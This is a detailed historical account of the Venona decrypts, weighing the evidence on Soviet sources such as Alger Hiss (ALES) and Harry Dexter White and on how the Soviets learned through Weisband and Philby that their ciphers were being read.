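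Haynes and Klehr later worked with Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who had copied extracts from its files by hand in the 1990s. In *Spies* (2009) they identified FOGEL, later PERS, as Russell McNutt, a civil engineer whom Julius Rosenberg had recruited. McNutt worked for Kellex, the company that designed the gaseous diffusion plant in Tennessee. A Kellex engineer could have obtained plant layouts, so the telegrams fit McNutt well, but they would also fit some of his colleagues. Singling him out depends on Vassiliev's notes, which outsiders cannot check against the files.

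If the notes are right, PERS was a less important source than the NSA supposed, because he was helping to build a factory, not designing the bomb, but Rosenberg had brought the KGB an atomic source besides Greenglass.

QUANTUM, or KVANT in Russian, visited the Soviet embassy in Washington on 14 June 1943. He said that his material was valuable and that he expected to be paid for it, and he received 300 dollars. A week later the residency telegraphed his account of a method for separating isotopes, which contained the only formula found in Venona. He does not appear in the messages after August.

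The meeting place seemed to identify KVANT. Alec Hobart of GCHQ recovered the word CARTHAGE, the cover name for Washington, and in 1979 this led to Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had defected to the Soviet Union. Pontecorvo had been in the United States on the date of the meeting, "probably" in Washington. This is weak evidence, because many other physicists could have been there too. The NSA's last version of the translation, from October 1979, still listed KVANT as unidentified. Vassiliev's notes point to Boris Podolsky, a Russian-born physicist who had written a famous paper with Einstein.

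VEKSEL's identity is uncertain. Hall's list of May 1945 gives VEKSEL as the director of the main research site, apparently Los Alamos, whose director was Robert Oppenheimer. But two months earlier, Moscow had told the residency to send someone to Chicago to re-establish contact with VEKSEL, when Oppenheimer was running the laboratory in New Mexico. The residency had also asked Moscow in December 1944 whether it had any information about Oppenheimer, which it is unlikely to have asked if he was its own agent. The telegrams show that the KGB wanted to reach VEKSEL, but not that he ever helped it.

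### How much the material helped the Soviet bomb

The best evidence in the traffic of the stolen material's value is an appraisal of 31 March 1945, in which Moscow rated individual papers from CHARLES. One contained a method of calculation that "will be used during the design". Others, together with material he had sent earlier, gave a "full and valuable" account of the stability of FUNICULAR, which Benson and Phillips think was the diffusion plant. Moscow also found MLAD's report of "great interest".

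So Soviet specialists were studying the papers and intended to use at least one of them. But the readable praise for Fuchs's work mostly concerns uranium separation, whereas the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used plutonium. No readable telegram contains a design for that bomb or an estimate of the time that espionage saved. Such documents would have gone by courier, and little of the New York traffic from 1945 is readable.

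The case that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb rests on Fuchs's confession and on Russian sources. In the early 1990s, Russian archives released reviews of the stolen material written by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project. In the same period Yuli Khariton, its chief weapon designer, said publicly that the 1949 bomb had copied the American one. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Besides obtaining a design, the Soviets had to find uranium and build a reactor to make the plutonium.

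## State Department and Treasury sources, and the disputes over Hiss and White

Most of the atomic spies confessed, fled abroad or came close to admitting what they had done. Alger Hiss of the State Department and Harry Dexter White of the Treasury denied the accusations against them until they died, so historians have had to debate their cases using a few telegrams and whatever evidence exists outside Venona.

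### Laurence Duggan

There is much less argument about Laurence Duggan, for years the State Department's leading specialist on Latin America. He appears in the telegrams as FRANK, SHERWOOD and PRINCE. A telegram of 2 September 1944, reproduced on the cover of the NSA's public history, changed SHERWOOD to PRINCE and also renamed Julius Rosenberg. According to Haynes and Klehr's *Venona*, Duggan gave the KGB information in 1943 and 1944 about Allied plans to invade Italy, a proposal for landings in Norway, American approaches to Argentina's military government, and talks with Britain about Middle Eastern oil.

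Other evidence points to Duggan. Hede Massing, who worked for the KGB in the 1930s and later broke with it, said she had recruited him. *The Haunted Wood* (1999), by the historian Allen Weinstein and the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev, quotes KGB files on him. In these accounts, he began handing over State Department papers for photographing in 1936, grew alarmed as Stalin's purges killed officials and diplomats, and tried more than once to stop. The KGB kept approaching him, even after he left the department in 1944.

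FBI agents questioned Duggan in December 1948. He told them that acquaintances had tried to recruit him in the 1930s and that he had refused. Ten days later he fell to his death from his office window in New York. Friends such as the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow defended his loyalty. His denial is hard to believe, because Massing, the telegrams and the KGB files all implicate him, and the files describe years of contact.

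### Message 1822 and Alger Hiss

Whittaker Chambers, an editor at *Time*, had been a courier for Soviet military intelligence in the 1930s. In August 1948 he accused Hiss of having been a Communist, and later that year he said Hiss had given him State Department documents. By then it was too late to prosecute Hiss for espionage in 1938, so the government charged him with perjury for denying that he had passed the documents. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. A second jury, which knew nothing of Venona, convicted him in January 1950, and he served almost four years in prison.

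Telegram 1822 is the one that connects Hiss with Venona. Anatoly Gorsky, the KGB resident in Washington, sent it to Moscow on 30 March 1945 under his cover name VADIM. Little of what his residency sent that year is readable, but this message has almost no gaps. Gorsky reported in it what somebody had learned in a chat with an agent called ALES.

ALES had worked for "the neighbours", here the GRU, continuously since 1935. Chambers also said that Hiss worked for the GRU, so the service matches, but the starting date fits less well. Kai Bird and Svetlana Chervonnaya, historians who believe ALES was somebody else, point out in The American Scholar's *The Mystery of Ales (Expanded Version)* that Chambers said Hiss had no GRU connection before 1937. Chambers did place Hiss in the Communist underground earlier, and a second-hand report might easily confuse that with work for the GRU.

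The later years are a bigger problem. Lowenthal (2000), a friend of Hiss and one of his lawyers, objects in *Venona and Alger Hiss* that nobody had accused Hiss of spying after 1938. Ehrman (2007) replies in *The Mystery of “ALES”*, an article in the CIA's journal, that Chambers broke with the Soviets in April 1938 and so could not have known what Hiss did afterwards. Lowenthal also considers it "reckless beyond belief" for the GRU to keep using a man whom a defector could expose. Chambers did denounce Hiss to a State Department official in 1939, but Hiss kept his job and was later promoted, which might have reassured the GRU.

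ALES led a small group of agents, most of them his relatives. Chambers accused Hiss's wife, Priscilla, of typing copies of documents. Hiss's brother Donald also worked at the State Department, and Benson and Phillips include him in the GRU group based on information from Chambers. But Lowenthal cites two occasions when Chambers told the FBI that, as far as he knew, Donald had never committed espionage. This part of the description therefore fits Hiss only if Donald or another relative became involved without Chambers knowing.

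According to the telegram, the group obtained "military information only", and ALES supplied State Department material irregularly because the GRU allegedly had little interest in it. This part of the telegram fits Hiss least well. The papers used to convict him were State Department documents, and Lowenthal notes that most of the typed pages came from a report on economic conditions in Manchuria. Ehrman answers that the documents Chambers produced also covered military and strategic questions. Benson and Phillips suspect that the KGB was playing down the value of a source its rival had held for ten years, which is possible but assumes that ALES was Hiss.

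The telegram also says that ALES worked with someone called POL', and that ALES and his group had recently received Soviet decorations. Neither detail has helped to identify ALES. The CIA suggested that POL' was Noel Field, a former State Department official, but neither the FBI nor the NSA seems to have agreed.

The last part rules out the most candidates. After the Yalta conference of February 1945, ALES was in Moscow, where a senior Soviet official passed on the GRU's thanks. ALES gave the impression that the official was Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister. Hiss flew from Yalta to Moscow with Edward Stettinius, the secretary of state, and on 13 February sat in the same box as Vyshinsky at the Bolshoi for *Swan Lake*. The only others from the State Department who made that journey were Stettinius; H. Freeman Matthews, who headed the European office; and Wilder Foote, an assistant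 to Stettinius.

### "Probably Alger Hiss"

Meredith Gardner did not identify ALES in his earliest surviving translation, from 1949 or 1950, though he later told Benson that he had believed ALES was Hiss. In a memorandum of 15 May 1950, the FBI called the match likely, citing Hiss's post at the State Department, his presence at Yalta, his brother's job and Chambers's accusation against Priscilla Hiss. In June Robert Lamphere listed ALES as "probably" Hiss, and the NSA kept that word in its final version of 1969. The FBI relied on Chambers to make sense of the group of relatives, so that part of the match does not independently confirm his story.

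In 1953 FBI agents asked several people who had been in Moscow during the visit what Hiss had done there. John Melby, a diplomat at the embassy, said that as far as he knew Hiss had behaved like everyone else in the party. Bird and Chervonnaya take these interviews as evidence that the FBI had doubts. The agents may instead have wanted a witness to support what they already believed, but they did not find one.

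Lowenthal suspected that the FBI had made the identification because it wanted new evidence while Hiss was appealing his conviction. But the FBI never used the telegram in court, which would have revealed that the Americans could read Soviet ciphers.

Lowenthal also disputed the translation. He argued that the man who went on to Moscow after Yalta in the NSA's English version could be Vyshinsky, with ALES still in the United States. The NSA refused to show him the Russian text, but released it in October 2005, after his death. Chervonnaya's *Retranslating Venona 1822*, published on a website that defends Hiss, gives a word-for-word translation. In her version, the Soviet official contacted ALES "already in Moscow", and she accepts that ALES was an American who had travelled there from Yalta, so Lowenthal was wrong on this point.

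The Russian text also weakens Benson and Phillips's guess that the "A." who talked to ALES was Iskhak Akhmerov, cover name ALBERT. The translators had read the name as "A." with very low confidence, and the released text has two Russian letters there, *p* and *ya*, which do not suggest ALBERT.

### A man called Hiss in a GRU telegram

Lowenthal found a better argument in a GRU telegram of 28 September 1943. In it, the GRU's New York chief told Moscow that "the neighbour", probably the KGB, had reported something about a person from the State Department "by the name of HISS". The next 121 code groups are unrecoverable, so the substance of the report is lost. The clerk spelled the surname in Latin letters and gave no first name, so the telegram could refer to Donald Hiss rather than Alger.

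Lowenthal thought this looked like the GRU's first mention of a stranger, reasoning that the station would have used Hiss's cover name if he had been its agent. Vitaly Pavlov, a retired KGB general who had supervised operations against the United States, went further, telling an interviewer that nobody named openly in the Venona telegrams could have been an agent.

That is false as a general rule. The KGB gave Theodore Hall's full name when it first reported on him, and the 1943 GRU telegram itself lists several agents' cover names with their real names. Eduard Mark, a US Air Force historian, pointed out in 2003 that the KGB and GRU used agents' real names in many other telegrams.

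Even so, the telegram's wording suggests that the New York station did not know Hiss. Benson and Phillips, who have no doubt of his guilt, admit that it "confuses the issue". They suggest that the GRU in Washington, or an illegal, may have been handling him without New York's knowledge. That would explain the wording, as would Lowenthal's view that Hiss was not an agent.

We can infer very little from Hiss's absence from other readable GRU telegrams. The GRU in Washington sent about 3,500 messages between 1943 and 1945, and the codebreakers could translate only 51, which dealt with the routine business of military attachés. The station used two series of pads in 1943, and Benson and Phillips guess that the espionage reports were in the series that nobody could read. *The Venona Cables*, a page on the website that defends Hiss, quotes an NSA monograph that describes this loss as particularly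 regrettable.

### The case for Wilder Foote

In his 2003 article, Mark also tried to identify ALES by elimination. He searched the National Archives for everyone in the American party who had gone from Yalta to Moscow, and found eight. According to Ehrman's summary, Mark compared their employment, movements and opportunities to meet Vyshinsky, and found that only Hiss met all the criteria. He concluded that ALES was "very probably Hiss". He ruled out Foote because Foote had spent the 1930s running small newspapers in Vermont, where Soviet intelligence was unlikely to have noticed him.

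Bird and Chervonnaya revived the case for Foote as ALES in 2007. They relied on another telegram from Gorsky, dated 5 March 1945, which Arlington Hall never read. Vassiliev had copied it from the KGB's files, and his notes became available after he used them in an unsuccessful libel suit against Lowenthal's publisher. In Chervonnaya's translation in *New “ALES” Cable*, Gorsky wrote that ALES had been at Yalta, had then left for Mexico City and "has not yet come back".

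Hiss and Foote had both travelled to a conference in Mexico City with Stettinius. Hiss was back in Washington by 22 February to prepare for the San Francisco conference that would found the United Nations, while Foote stayed in Mexico. Hiss was ill with flu for several days, spoke on an NBC radio programme on the evening of 3 March, and took part in a radio press conference on the morning Gorsky wrote. Bird and Chervonnaya reasoned that Gorsky, whose official job was press officer, must have known Hiss was back, and that ALES therefore could not be Hiss.

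This is the strongest evidence found against the identification. Ehrman replies that a busy resident had more important work than following State Department broadcasts, and that Gorsky simply made a mistake. The same telegram supports this explanation, because it contains another sign that Gorsky's information was out of date. He wrote that RUBLE, his only route to ALES, was travelling on business in Italy. The codebreakers thought that RUBLE was probably Harold Glasser, a Treasury official. Chervonnaya's own research in Treasury files shows that Glasser's last Italian trip had ended in June 1944 and that he was in Washington in early March 1945. If RUBLE was Glasser, Gorsky did not know where either RUBLE or ALES was.

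The rest of the case for Foote is thin. Bird and Chervonnaya note that he had left-wing friends and access to documents that reached Moscow, and that the defector Igor Gouzenko had reported a spy who was an "assistant to Stettinius". That was Foote's formal title, but it could also loosely describe Hiss. Bird and Chervonnaya acknowledge that the FBI investigated Foote several times and found no evidence of disloyalty.

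| Clue about ALES | Hiss | Foote |
|---|---|---|
| Went to Yalta, then Moscow | Yes | Yes |
| Working for the GRU since 1935 | Chambers accused him, though from a later date | Newspaper editor in Vermont, no known GRU link |
| Led a group mostly of relatives | Chambers accused his wife | No evidence |
| Still in Mexico on 5 March 1945 | No | Yes |
| Past connection with "Carl" | Chambers used that name | No evidence |

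The last clue is in the same telegram of 5 March, where Gorsky wrote that after contact with "Carl" was lost, ALES had come into contact with POL', while RUBLE had declined to do so. Chambers called himself Carl in the underground, from which he disappeared in 1938. Chervonnaya objects that other people used the name, including Akhmerov. But Akhmerov was a KGB officer, and the passage is about a group connected with the GRU. The telegram that Bird and Chervonnaya use to clear Hiss therefore also appears to connect ALES with Chambers, Hiss's accuser.

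Gorsky's proposal that a Soviet representative approach ALES, ideally at the San Francisco conference, also helps explain why a KGB officer was writing about a GRU agent. Benson and Phillips had already guessed that the KGB wanted to take Hiss over to improve its coverage of the conference, where he was secretary-general.

### Vassiliev's notebooks

Vassiliev made his notes between 1994 and 1996 for a book project that Russia's foreign intelligence service had approved. He read KGB files in the service's press office and filled 1,115 notebook pages with summaries and handwritten copies of documents. *The Haunted Wood* used some of this material, but it frustrated critics by replacing the cover name ALES with Hiss's name in square brackets when it quoted documents. The notebooks became public in 2009, when Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev published *Spies*.

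Outsiders cannot check Vassiliev's notes, the intelligence service decided which files he could see, and his quotation marks may not always enclose exact wording. Chervonnaya noticed that his version of the 5 March telegram refers to the "Communist Party", whereas KGB officers normally wrote "fellow countrymen". Lowenthal also complained that the publisher had paid an association of retired KGB officers for exclusive access.

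In their favour, Vassiliev's notes often agree with Venona telegrams that the NSA had not yet released when he made them, and they sometimes fill gaps in those telegrams. They have also cleared people, including Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. Mark argued in 1998 that Hopkins was the source called "19" in a 1943 telegram, but withdrew the claim after the notebooks showed that 19 was a cover name for Duggan. A forger trying to exaggerate Soviet espionage would be unlikely to replace Hopkins with a Latin America specialist.

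In *Spies*, Haynes and Klehr use the notebooks to argue that the Hiss case is closed. A 1936 KGB report identifies Hiss, by his real name, as a Communist who had tried to recruit Noel Field, apparently unaware that Field already had ties to the KGB. In April 1945 Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, wrote that RUBLE had learned from his friend ALES that their old GRU group had received decorations, which matches message 1822. In December 1948 Gorsky compiled a list of agents exposed by defectors, which includes Hiss, under the name LEONARD, in the group that Chambers had betrayed.

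The 1936 report is the most valuable of these because the KGB wrote it long before Chambers publicly accused anyone. Gorsky's list is weaker evidence because Chambers's accusations had been widely reported by December 1948, so Gorsky could have copied some of the names, although the list also contains cover names that were not public. It does not include the name ALES. Bird and Chervonnaya had earlier complained that the documents leaked to Vassiliev and Weinstein contained only five pages mentioning Hiss, all from one file. That is less surprising if Hiss worked for the GRU, whose archives remain closed.

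The same limitation applies to Russian statements that appeared to clear Hiss. In October 1992 General Dmitri Volkogonov, who oversaw the Soviet archives for President Yeltsin, declared that KGB documents did not list Hiss as a recruited agent, but KGB files alone could not have settled the matter. Lowenthal says Volkogonov also examined the GRU's archives. But according to History News Network, a website where historians publish commentary, he retracted the statement within weeks because his search had not covered the GRU.

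Jeff Kisseloff, a researcher for Hiss in the 1970s, published the most recent full defence of him, *Rewriting Hisstory* (2025). The book draws on a large collection of FBI files to argue that Hiss was framed. Much of the dispute over the trial concerns the typewriter on which Priscilla supposedly copied documents. Lowenthal had already argued that the FBI hid evidence that the machine shown in court was not the Hisses'. If he and Kisseloff are right, the conviction is unsafe. But problems with the typewriter would not account for the 1936 report or the agent who travelled from Yalta to Moscow.

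Chambers's testimony, the documents he produced, Massing's evidence at the second trial and the 1936 report are all evidence against Hiss that did not come from codebreaking. Chambers's credibility is open to attack because, before he produced the papers, he had denied under oath that there was any espionage. The 1936 report depends on Vassiliev's copying. But these sources did not depend on one another in the way the FBI's first identification of ALES depended on Chambers. Taken with the journey to Moscow and the link to Carl, they make it very likely that Hiss was ALES. The evidence that he spied in the 1930s is stronger than the evidence that he was still spying in 1945, which comes almost entirely from Gorsky's telegrams.

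### Harry Dexter White in the telegrams

White was the Treasury's chief international economist and, with John Maynard Keynes, the main designer of the International Monetary Fund. Chambers and Elizabeth Bentley both told the FBI that he had helped the Soviets. He denied this before a congressional committee on 13 August 1948 and died three days later of a heart attack.

White appears in seventeen telegrams under the names JURIST, LAWYER and RICHARD. Arguments about him tend to mix up three separate questions, which are whether these names refer to him, whether he knew whom he was talking to, and whether what he did was espionage. The evidence that the names refer to White is good, but the evidence on the other two questions is weaker.

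The analysts took some time to identify JURIST as White. They first read the name as GEORGE, and Oliver Kirby thought he worked at the State Department. Lamphere considered Samuel Rosenman, Roosevelt's speechwriter, before telling Gardner in June 1950 that JURIST was probably White. Benson and Phillips credit a telegram of 4–5 August 1944 with settling the matter. In it, JURIST was about to leave for Normandy and London with Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, and White made that trip.

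A telegram of January 1945 supports the identification of RICHARD as White. Gregory Silvermaster, who ran a group of government sources for the KGB, had reported that RICHARD would soon become an assistant secretary. The KGB's New York resident thought this was a slip of the pen, but White did become an assistant secretary that month. Even White's defenders generally accept that he was the man in the telegrams.

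White, whose cover name was LAWYER, was not a source for at least one of the telegrams that mention him. In September 1944 the New York residency sent Moscow a report by Donald Maclean, the British diplomat, on plans for occupied Germany. It mentions White only as one of the officials who opposed a proposal about the currency for American troops. Maclean presumably did not know that White had a KGB cover name.

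### The conversation of 31 July 1944

The August telegram describes a meeting in White's apartment with someone called KOLTSOV, who asked him about American policy on a wide range of subjects. White said Germany should pay reparations fixed in marks, which the Allies could later reduce if Germany behaved, and that they should reoccupy the country if it did not. He described preparations for a ten-billion-dollar credit to the Soviet Union. He thought Americans regarded the Baltic states as territory the Soviets had seized, but would not object to the restoration of the 1940 frontier. He also expected Roosevelt to win the election.

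Then they discussed how to continue. White said that he did not worry about his own safety, but that exposure would cause a political scandal and discredit supporters of the New Deal, so he would have to be very cautious. He said his wife was ready for any sacrifice. He had no suitable apartment for regular meetings and proposed occasional conversations of up to half an hour in his car. They agreed to meet again between 17 and 19 August.

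KOLTSOV was a Soviet monetary expert who had attended conferences in Washington, so White could have known him through work. James Boughton, the IMF's historian, has argued since 2000 that the case against White remains unproven, because dealing with Soviet officials was part of White's job and the Soviet Union was an ally. Treasury files record such official meetings. Chervonnaya cites one from May 1944 between White and two Soviet financial experts, for which a member of White's staff wrote a memorandum.

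But officials do not normally arrange to discuss policy with foreign counterparts while driving around in a car. White's concern about exposure also suggests that he knew he was doing something improper. The text does not show that he knew KOLTSOV was connected with the KGB. White also asked whether he should do something about "his work with us", but five code groups are missing from the question, so he may have been offering either to stop or to do more. KOLTSOV told him to refrain.

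KOLTSOV wrote the only account of the meeting, and he might have exaggerated White's commitment in order to please Moscow. Other telegrams give his account some support, however. In October Silvermaster complained that the KGB had sent a special man to question RICHARD (White) when Silvermaster was already doing that job. So the KGB arranged KOLTSOV's visit, rather than hearing later about an ordinary talk between two economists. In March 1945 Moscow tried to explain why it had sent him, but most of that message is unreadable.

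### The daughter's school fees

On 20 November 1944 the New York residency reported that RICHARD's wife had complained about money. Silvermaster had told her the Soviets would gladly help, because they did not want the couple to leave Washington. He thought RICHARD would refuse a regular payment but might accept gifts towards his daughter's expenses, which could reach 2,000 dollars a year. Akhmerov believed Moscow would agree to pay for her education. The residency asked for a quick answer and added that RICHARD had "taken the offer of assistance favorably".

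The telegram is strong evidence that the KGB valued White and wanted to keep him in his job. It also describes his wife as aware of "her husband's participation with us", which bears on what the Whites knew. But nearly all of its information came through Silvermaster, who had a strong reason to present White as a willing member of his group. No other telegram about White shows whether Moscow approved the money or whether anyone paid it. White may have thought a friend was offering to help, although it is hard to see why a friend would have to consult the Soviets.

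### Whether it was espionage

Much of what White told the Soviets was opinion, or policy that the administration would soon announce. In January 1945 Silvermaster reported RICHARD's advice that Moscow could get a loan on better terms than the six billion dollars at 2 to 2.5 per cent it had requested. Morgenthau had just proposed to Roosevelt a loan of ten billion dollars at 2 per cent. White was telling a borrower to ask for more and giving away his department's position before Roosevelt had agreed to it, but he was not inventing a policy to suit the Soviets.

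White's conduct in the telegrams from the San Francisco conference is harder to defend. He attended as an adviser to the American delegation. In April Moscow told Akhmerov to arrange with Silvermaster how the KGB would keep in touch with RICHARD there. In early May the KGB officer Vladimir Pravdin, who was covering the conference for TASS, reported RICHARD's view that President Truman and Stettinius wanted the conference to succeed "at any price". RICHARD also suggested that the Soviets could use a press conference to counter American attempts to put them at a disadvantage. White may have believed that he was talking to a journalist, but he was still advising the other side in a negotiation.

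Haynes and Klehr emphasize San Francisco and also accuse White of helping other Soviet sources find and keep jobs at the Treasury. Bentley told the FBI that White had given Sonia Gold a secretarial post so that she could help copy documents. Benn Steil, in *The Battle of Bretton Woods* (2013), agrees that White worked secretly with the Soviets. Steil found an unpublished essay in which White admired the Soviet economy, but he also shows that White pushed hard for American interests in negotiations with Keynes.

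Boughton sees the same conversations as diplomacy by a man who was sometimes indiscreet. Bruce Craig, who is often grouped with Boughton as a defender of White, concludes in *Treasonable Doubt* (2004) that White did pass information to the Soviets and that this was a kind of espionage. But Craig thinks White wanted the wartime alliance to last and did not bend American policy to suit Moscow.

Craig's position fits the evidence best. A person can commit espionage without changing policy or believing that he is harming his country. Whether White broke the law is less clear, because the Espionage Act of 1917 covered national defence information, and loan terms might not have qualified. The most concrete evidence that he handed over anything in writing comes from outside Venona. It is a memorandum on Treasury and State Department business, in White's own handwriting, that was among the papers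 Chambers hid in 1938.

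## How Moscow learned that its messages were being read

The KGB first heard that the Americans were attacking Soviet codes in the spring of 1944, several months before Arlington Hall found reused key in KGB telegrams. It later got much better information from two agents: William Weisband, who worked at Arlington Hall from 1944 to 1950, and Kim Philby, who received reports on the decrypts in Washington from 1949.

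### The warning of 1944

In November 1945 Elizabeth Bentley told the FBI that Lauchlin Currie, an economist on President Roosevelt's staff, had informed George Silverman, an Air Staff employee, that the United States was about to break the Soviet code. She later dated the leak to the spring of 1944. Bentley had passed the news to her superior "Bill" (Iskhak Akhmerov), who wondered whether it was a trap and ordered her network to find out which code was in danger. As far as she knew, the network never found out.

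NSA's classified history sets out the evidence for her story. Currie told the FBI in 1947 that he might have heard of such a development but did not recall mentioning it to Silverman. Five years later he told a grand jury that he had never discussed it with anyone. But a senior official who had worked with him said Currie had admitted that he "tipped off" the Russians because he thought it wrong to break an ally's code. A second acquaintance had a similar memory, but it was too vague to use in court.

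The warning was inaccurate. In the spring of 1944 the Army could not read any Soviet diplomatic traffic, and Benson and Phillips think nobody could have predicted a breakthrough before late November. Currie may have heard about minor successes against Soviet military and police messages. He may also have assumed that people who could read German and Japanese ciphers would soon read Soviet ones.

The KGB hurriedly changed its indicators on 1 May 1944, possibly because of Currie, but the change ended up helping Arlington Hall. Benson and Phillips suggest that the KGB's cipher staff may have wanted to show Lavrenti Beria, the head of Soviet state security, that they had done something, but admit that the change may have had nothing to do with Currie.

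Frank Rowlett of Arlington Hall remembered Colonel Carter Clarke visiting, probably that same spring, with an order to stop work on Soviet diplomatic messages. Clarke said the order came from Eleanor Roosevelt and told his officers to ignore it. Currie had easy access to the White House and could have been behind the order, but this is a guess based on Rowlett's memory alone.

### What Weisband saw

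Weisband had been a KGB agent since 1934, according to *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* (Benson and Schindler, 2003), which two NSA officers wrote using Soviet records. In 1941 and 1942 he collected aircraft documents in Los Angeles from Jones Orin York, a Northrop employee. At their first meeting, Weisband identified himself with half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple, and York had the other half.

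The Army drafted Weisband in September 1942 and later sent him to North Africa and Italy as a signals intelligence officer. Colonel Harold Hayes, who had run Army codebreaking in the Mediterranean, arranged his transfer to Arlington Hall as a linguist. Rowlett noticed that Weisband had arrived without the usual security check, but Hayes vouched for him. Weisband probably joined the Russian section in about January 1945 and stayed on after the war as a civilian.

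For two or three years Weisband was the section's best Russian linguist. Colleagues with a language problem asked him for help, which gave him a reason to visit almost any desk. He was standing behind Meredith Gardner in December 1946 when Gardner worked out the list of atomic scientists. Some books say it was Philby who stood there, but Gardner said it was Weisband.

Benson and Phillips collected other examples from Weisband's colleagues. After Raymond Van Houten briefed senior officials on which Soviet systems the Army had broken, Weisband would press him to explain how the analysts had done it. Weisband asked the section's secretary to show him anything interesting she typed, and asked another employee for a monthly report meant only for Hayes. He also helped run a practice exercise that taught new analysts to attack KGB messages. Nobody kept close track of documents, so he could have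 taken papers home, photographed them overnight and returned them in the morning.

We know less about what Weisband told the KGB. Yuri Modin, a former KGB officer, later confirmed that Weisband had reported Gardner's success with the list of scientists. Benson and Schindler conclude that Moscow knew about Venona years before President Truman did.

### How the FBI found him

The decrypts led the FBI to Weisband indirectly. In 1949 the FBI identified the cover name NIK as Amadeo Sabatini, who told agents that he had handled York. On 10 April 1950 York told the FBI that an earlier handler was called Bill and had a surname something like "Vilesband". York recognised Weisband from a photograph and later picked him out of a crowd. Arlington Hall suspended Weisband on 12 May. He never confessed, and the government did not try him for espionage.

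Investigators had earlier chances to catch him. In 1948 the FBI learned that he had been in touch with a suspected Communist official in California. Probably in 1949, two colleagues secretly told Army intelligence that they doubted his loyalty. But an Army background investigation in early 1950 found nothing against him.

Weisband is very probably the agent ZVENO ("link"), who appears in three telegrams. In June 1943 the New York residency reported that ZVENO had spent four weeks on an Italian course in "...INGTON, VIRGINIA" and expected to reach Britain at the end of July. Weisband took a course at Arlington Hall from 3 June to 6 July and arrived in Britain around 29 July. A Soviet officer was to approach ZVENO in London with the words "Hullo, Bill. Greetings from Grigorij", and ZVENO was to mention the West Coast in reply. Grigorij Kheifits was then the KGB resident in San Francisco.

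Despite these matches, in 1995 Benson and Phillips called the identification only "possibly" correct. No record stated that Weisband's course was in Italian, and some other agency might have taught Italian in Arlington. The February 1945 telegram was also a problem because it connected ZVENO with Soviet naval intelligence, and Weisband had no known link to that service.

Benson and Schindler later found a CIA official who recalled Weisband saying that he had interpreted for a Soviet naval delegation in the Mediterranean. They also explained the third telegram, which reports that the KGB heard from ZVENO's brother through the wife of an agent called VOLUNTEER. They identify her as Lona Cohen, a KGB agent who worked as a nanny for the family of the jeweller Harry Winston. Weisband's brother sold diamonds for Winston's firm. NSA's public history now treats the identification of Weisband as ZVENO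 as settled.

The telegrams could not have exposed him in time. The telegram that mentions the Italian course used the Petsamo codebook, which Arlington Hall broke more than three years after his suspension.

### Black Friday

By 1948 the Americans, with British help, were reading Soviet military, police and industrial messages. These were separate from the old telegrams of Venona, and some were recent enough to show what Soviet forces were doing. Then the Soviets changed one system after another, and the codebreakers lost them all. American codebreakers called this "Black Friday", but sources disagree about when it happened:

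| Source | Date |
|---|---|
| Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* | 29 October 1948 |
| NSA's classified history | 20 December 1949 |
| Benson and Schindler | Over several months from mid-1948 |

In the classified history, the second date, a Tuesday, appears in a story that Benson and Phillips treat as a legend. In that story, the Americans read diplomatic messages until that day and then permanently lost the ability to read them. The story concerns different systems from those lost in 1948.

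The losses attributed to Black Friday, supposedly 29 October 1948, had started earlier. In August the Soviets had ordered the greatest possible use of landlines for enciphered messages, which kept those messages off the radio. A US Navy office had already circulated a study of this and other changes on 26 October. *The Korean War*, which the NSA's history centre published in 2000, also spreads the losses over several months of 1948 and notes that none happened at the end of a week. Gonzalez (2020), in a journal for former intelligence officers, describes a process that took months. Black Friday is therefore best understood as a series of losses in the second half of 1948. There may have been an especially large change in late October, because the head of GCHQ wrote to Hayes in mid-November about the sudden disappearance of high-grade traffic.

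Arlington Hall's formal inquiry concluded that the change was routine and that the Soviets' own security staff had recognised the weakness of their ciphers. The Navy study also found no clear evidence of a leak and considered the changes reasonable precautions. Both conclusions were defensible in 1948, because any competent service reviews its ciphers, and sending messages by landline is safer whether or not an enemy can read them. Rowlett and Clarke nevertheless suspected a spy.

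The evidence for betrayal came out decades later. According to a 1948 KGB memorandum quoted by Benson and Schindler, Weisband's documents had revealed what the Americans were learning about Soviet forces, industry and atomic work, and Soviet security had responded with "a number of defensive measures" that made American codebreaking less effective. In July 1948 Weisband, fearing exposure, asked his handler to have Moscow change its ciphers more slowly.

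KGB officers had an interest in crediting their own agent, and the quoted passage does not list the systems that changed. Some of the changes may have been due anyway. But Weisband's request makes little sense unless he could see that Moscow was acting on his reports. His betrayal therefore very probably caused at least some of the losses, though Benson and Phillips are right that no single change "can be absolutely attributed" to him.

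Benson and Schindler consider the loss of access to Soviet military messages the worst disaster in American intelligence history, partly because North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 without warning from signals intelligence. The loss is well established, but it is uncertain whether those messages would have revealed the invasion.

### Philby and the search for HOMER

Philby, a long-standing KGB agent, arrived in Washington in October 1949 to represent MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, in its work with the CIA and the FBI. His predecessor, Peter Dwyer, had been receiving Venona material from Robert Lamphere of the FBI and Philip Howse, the British codebreaker at Arlington Hall, so Philby presumably inherited a file of it.

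From April 1950 Howse sent numbered reports to GCHQ. Each had a covering letter about what the KGB messages revealed, with new or revised translations attached. Philby had access to every report up to at least the twenty-ninth, dated 1 June 1951. NSA's public history calls what he received "summaries", but if his copies included the attachments, he was reading the translations themselves. He rarely visited Arlington Hall and said little when he met Gardner there.

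Philby was therefore well placed to follow the search for HOMER, the source of British documents in wartime Washington. In February 1949 Gardner was still unsure whether the "G" in some telegrams was a person. In August 1950 an Arlington Hall analyst, Carolyn Gray, recovered a passage saying that somebody had given G the job of deciphering a telegram from Churchill to Roosevelt. Her colleagues immediately suspected that G was the source, and told the British. In early spring 1951 the codebreakers found HOMER's name at the start of another telegram, and a detail about his wife soon pointed to Donald Maclean.

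Maclean was by then working at the Foreign Office in London. Guy Burgess, another KGB agent, had been living in Philby's house while working at the British embassy. The embassy was sending Burgess home for misconduct, and in his memoir *My Silent War* (1968), Philby describes using him to carry the warning. On the night of 25 May 1951, Burgess and Maclean took a ferry from Southampton to France and went on to the Soviet Union. Burgess's flight drew suspicion to Philby, who was back in London by about 10 June.

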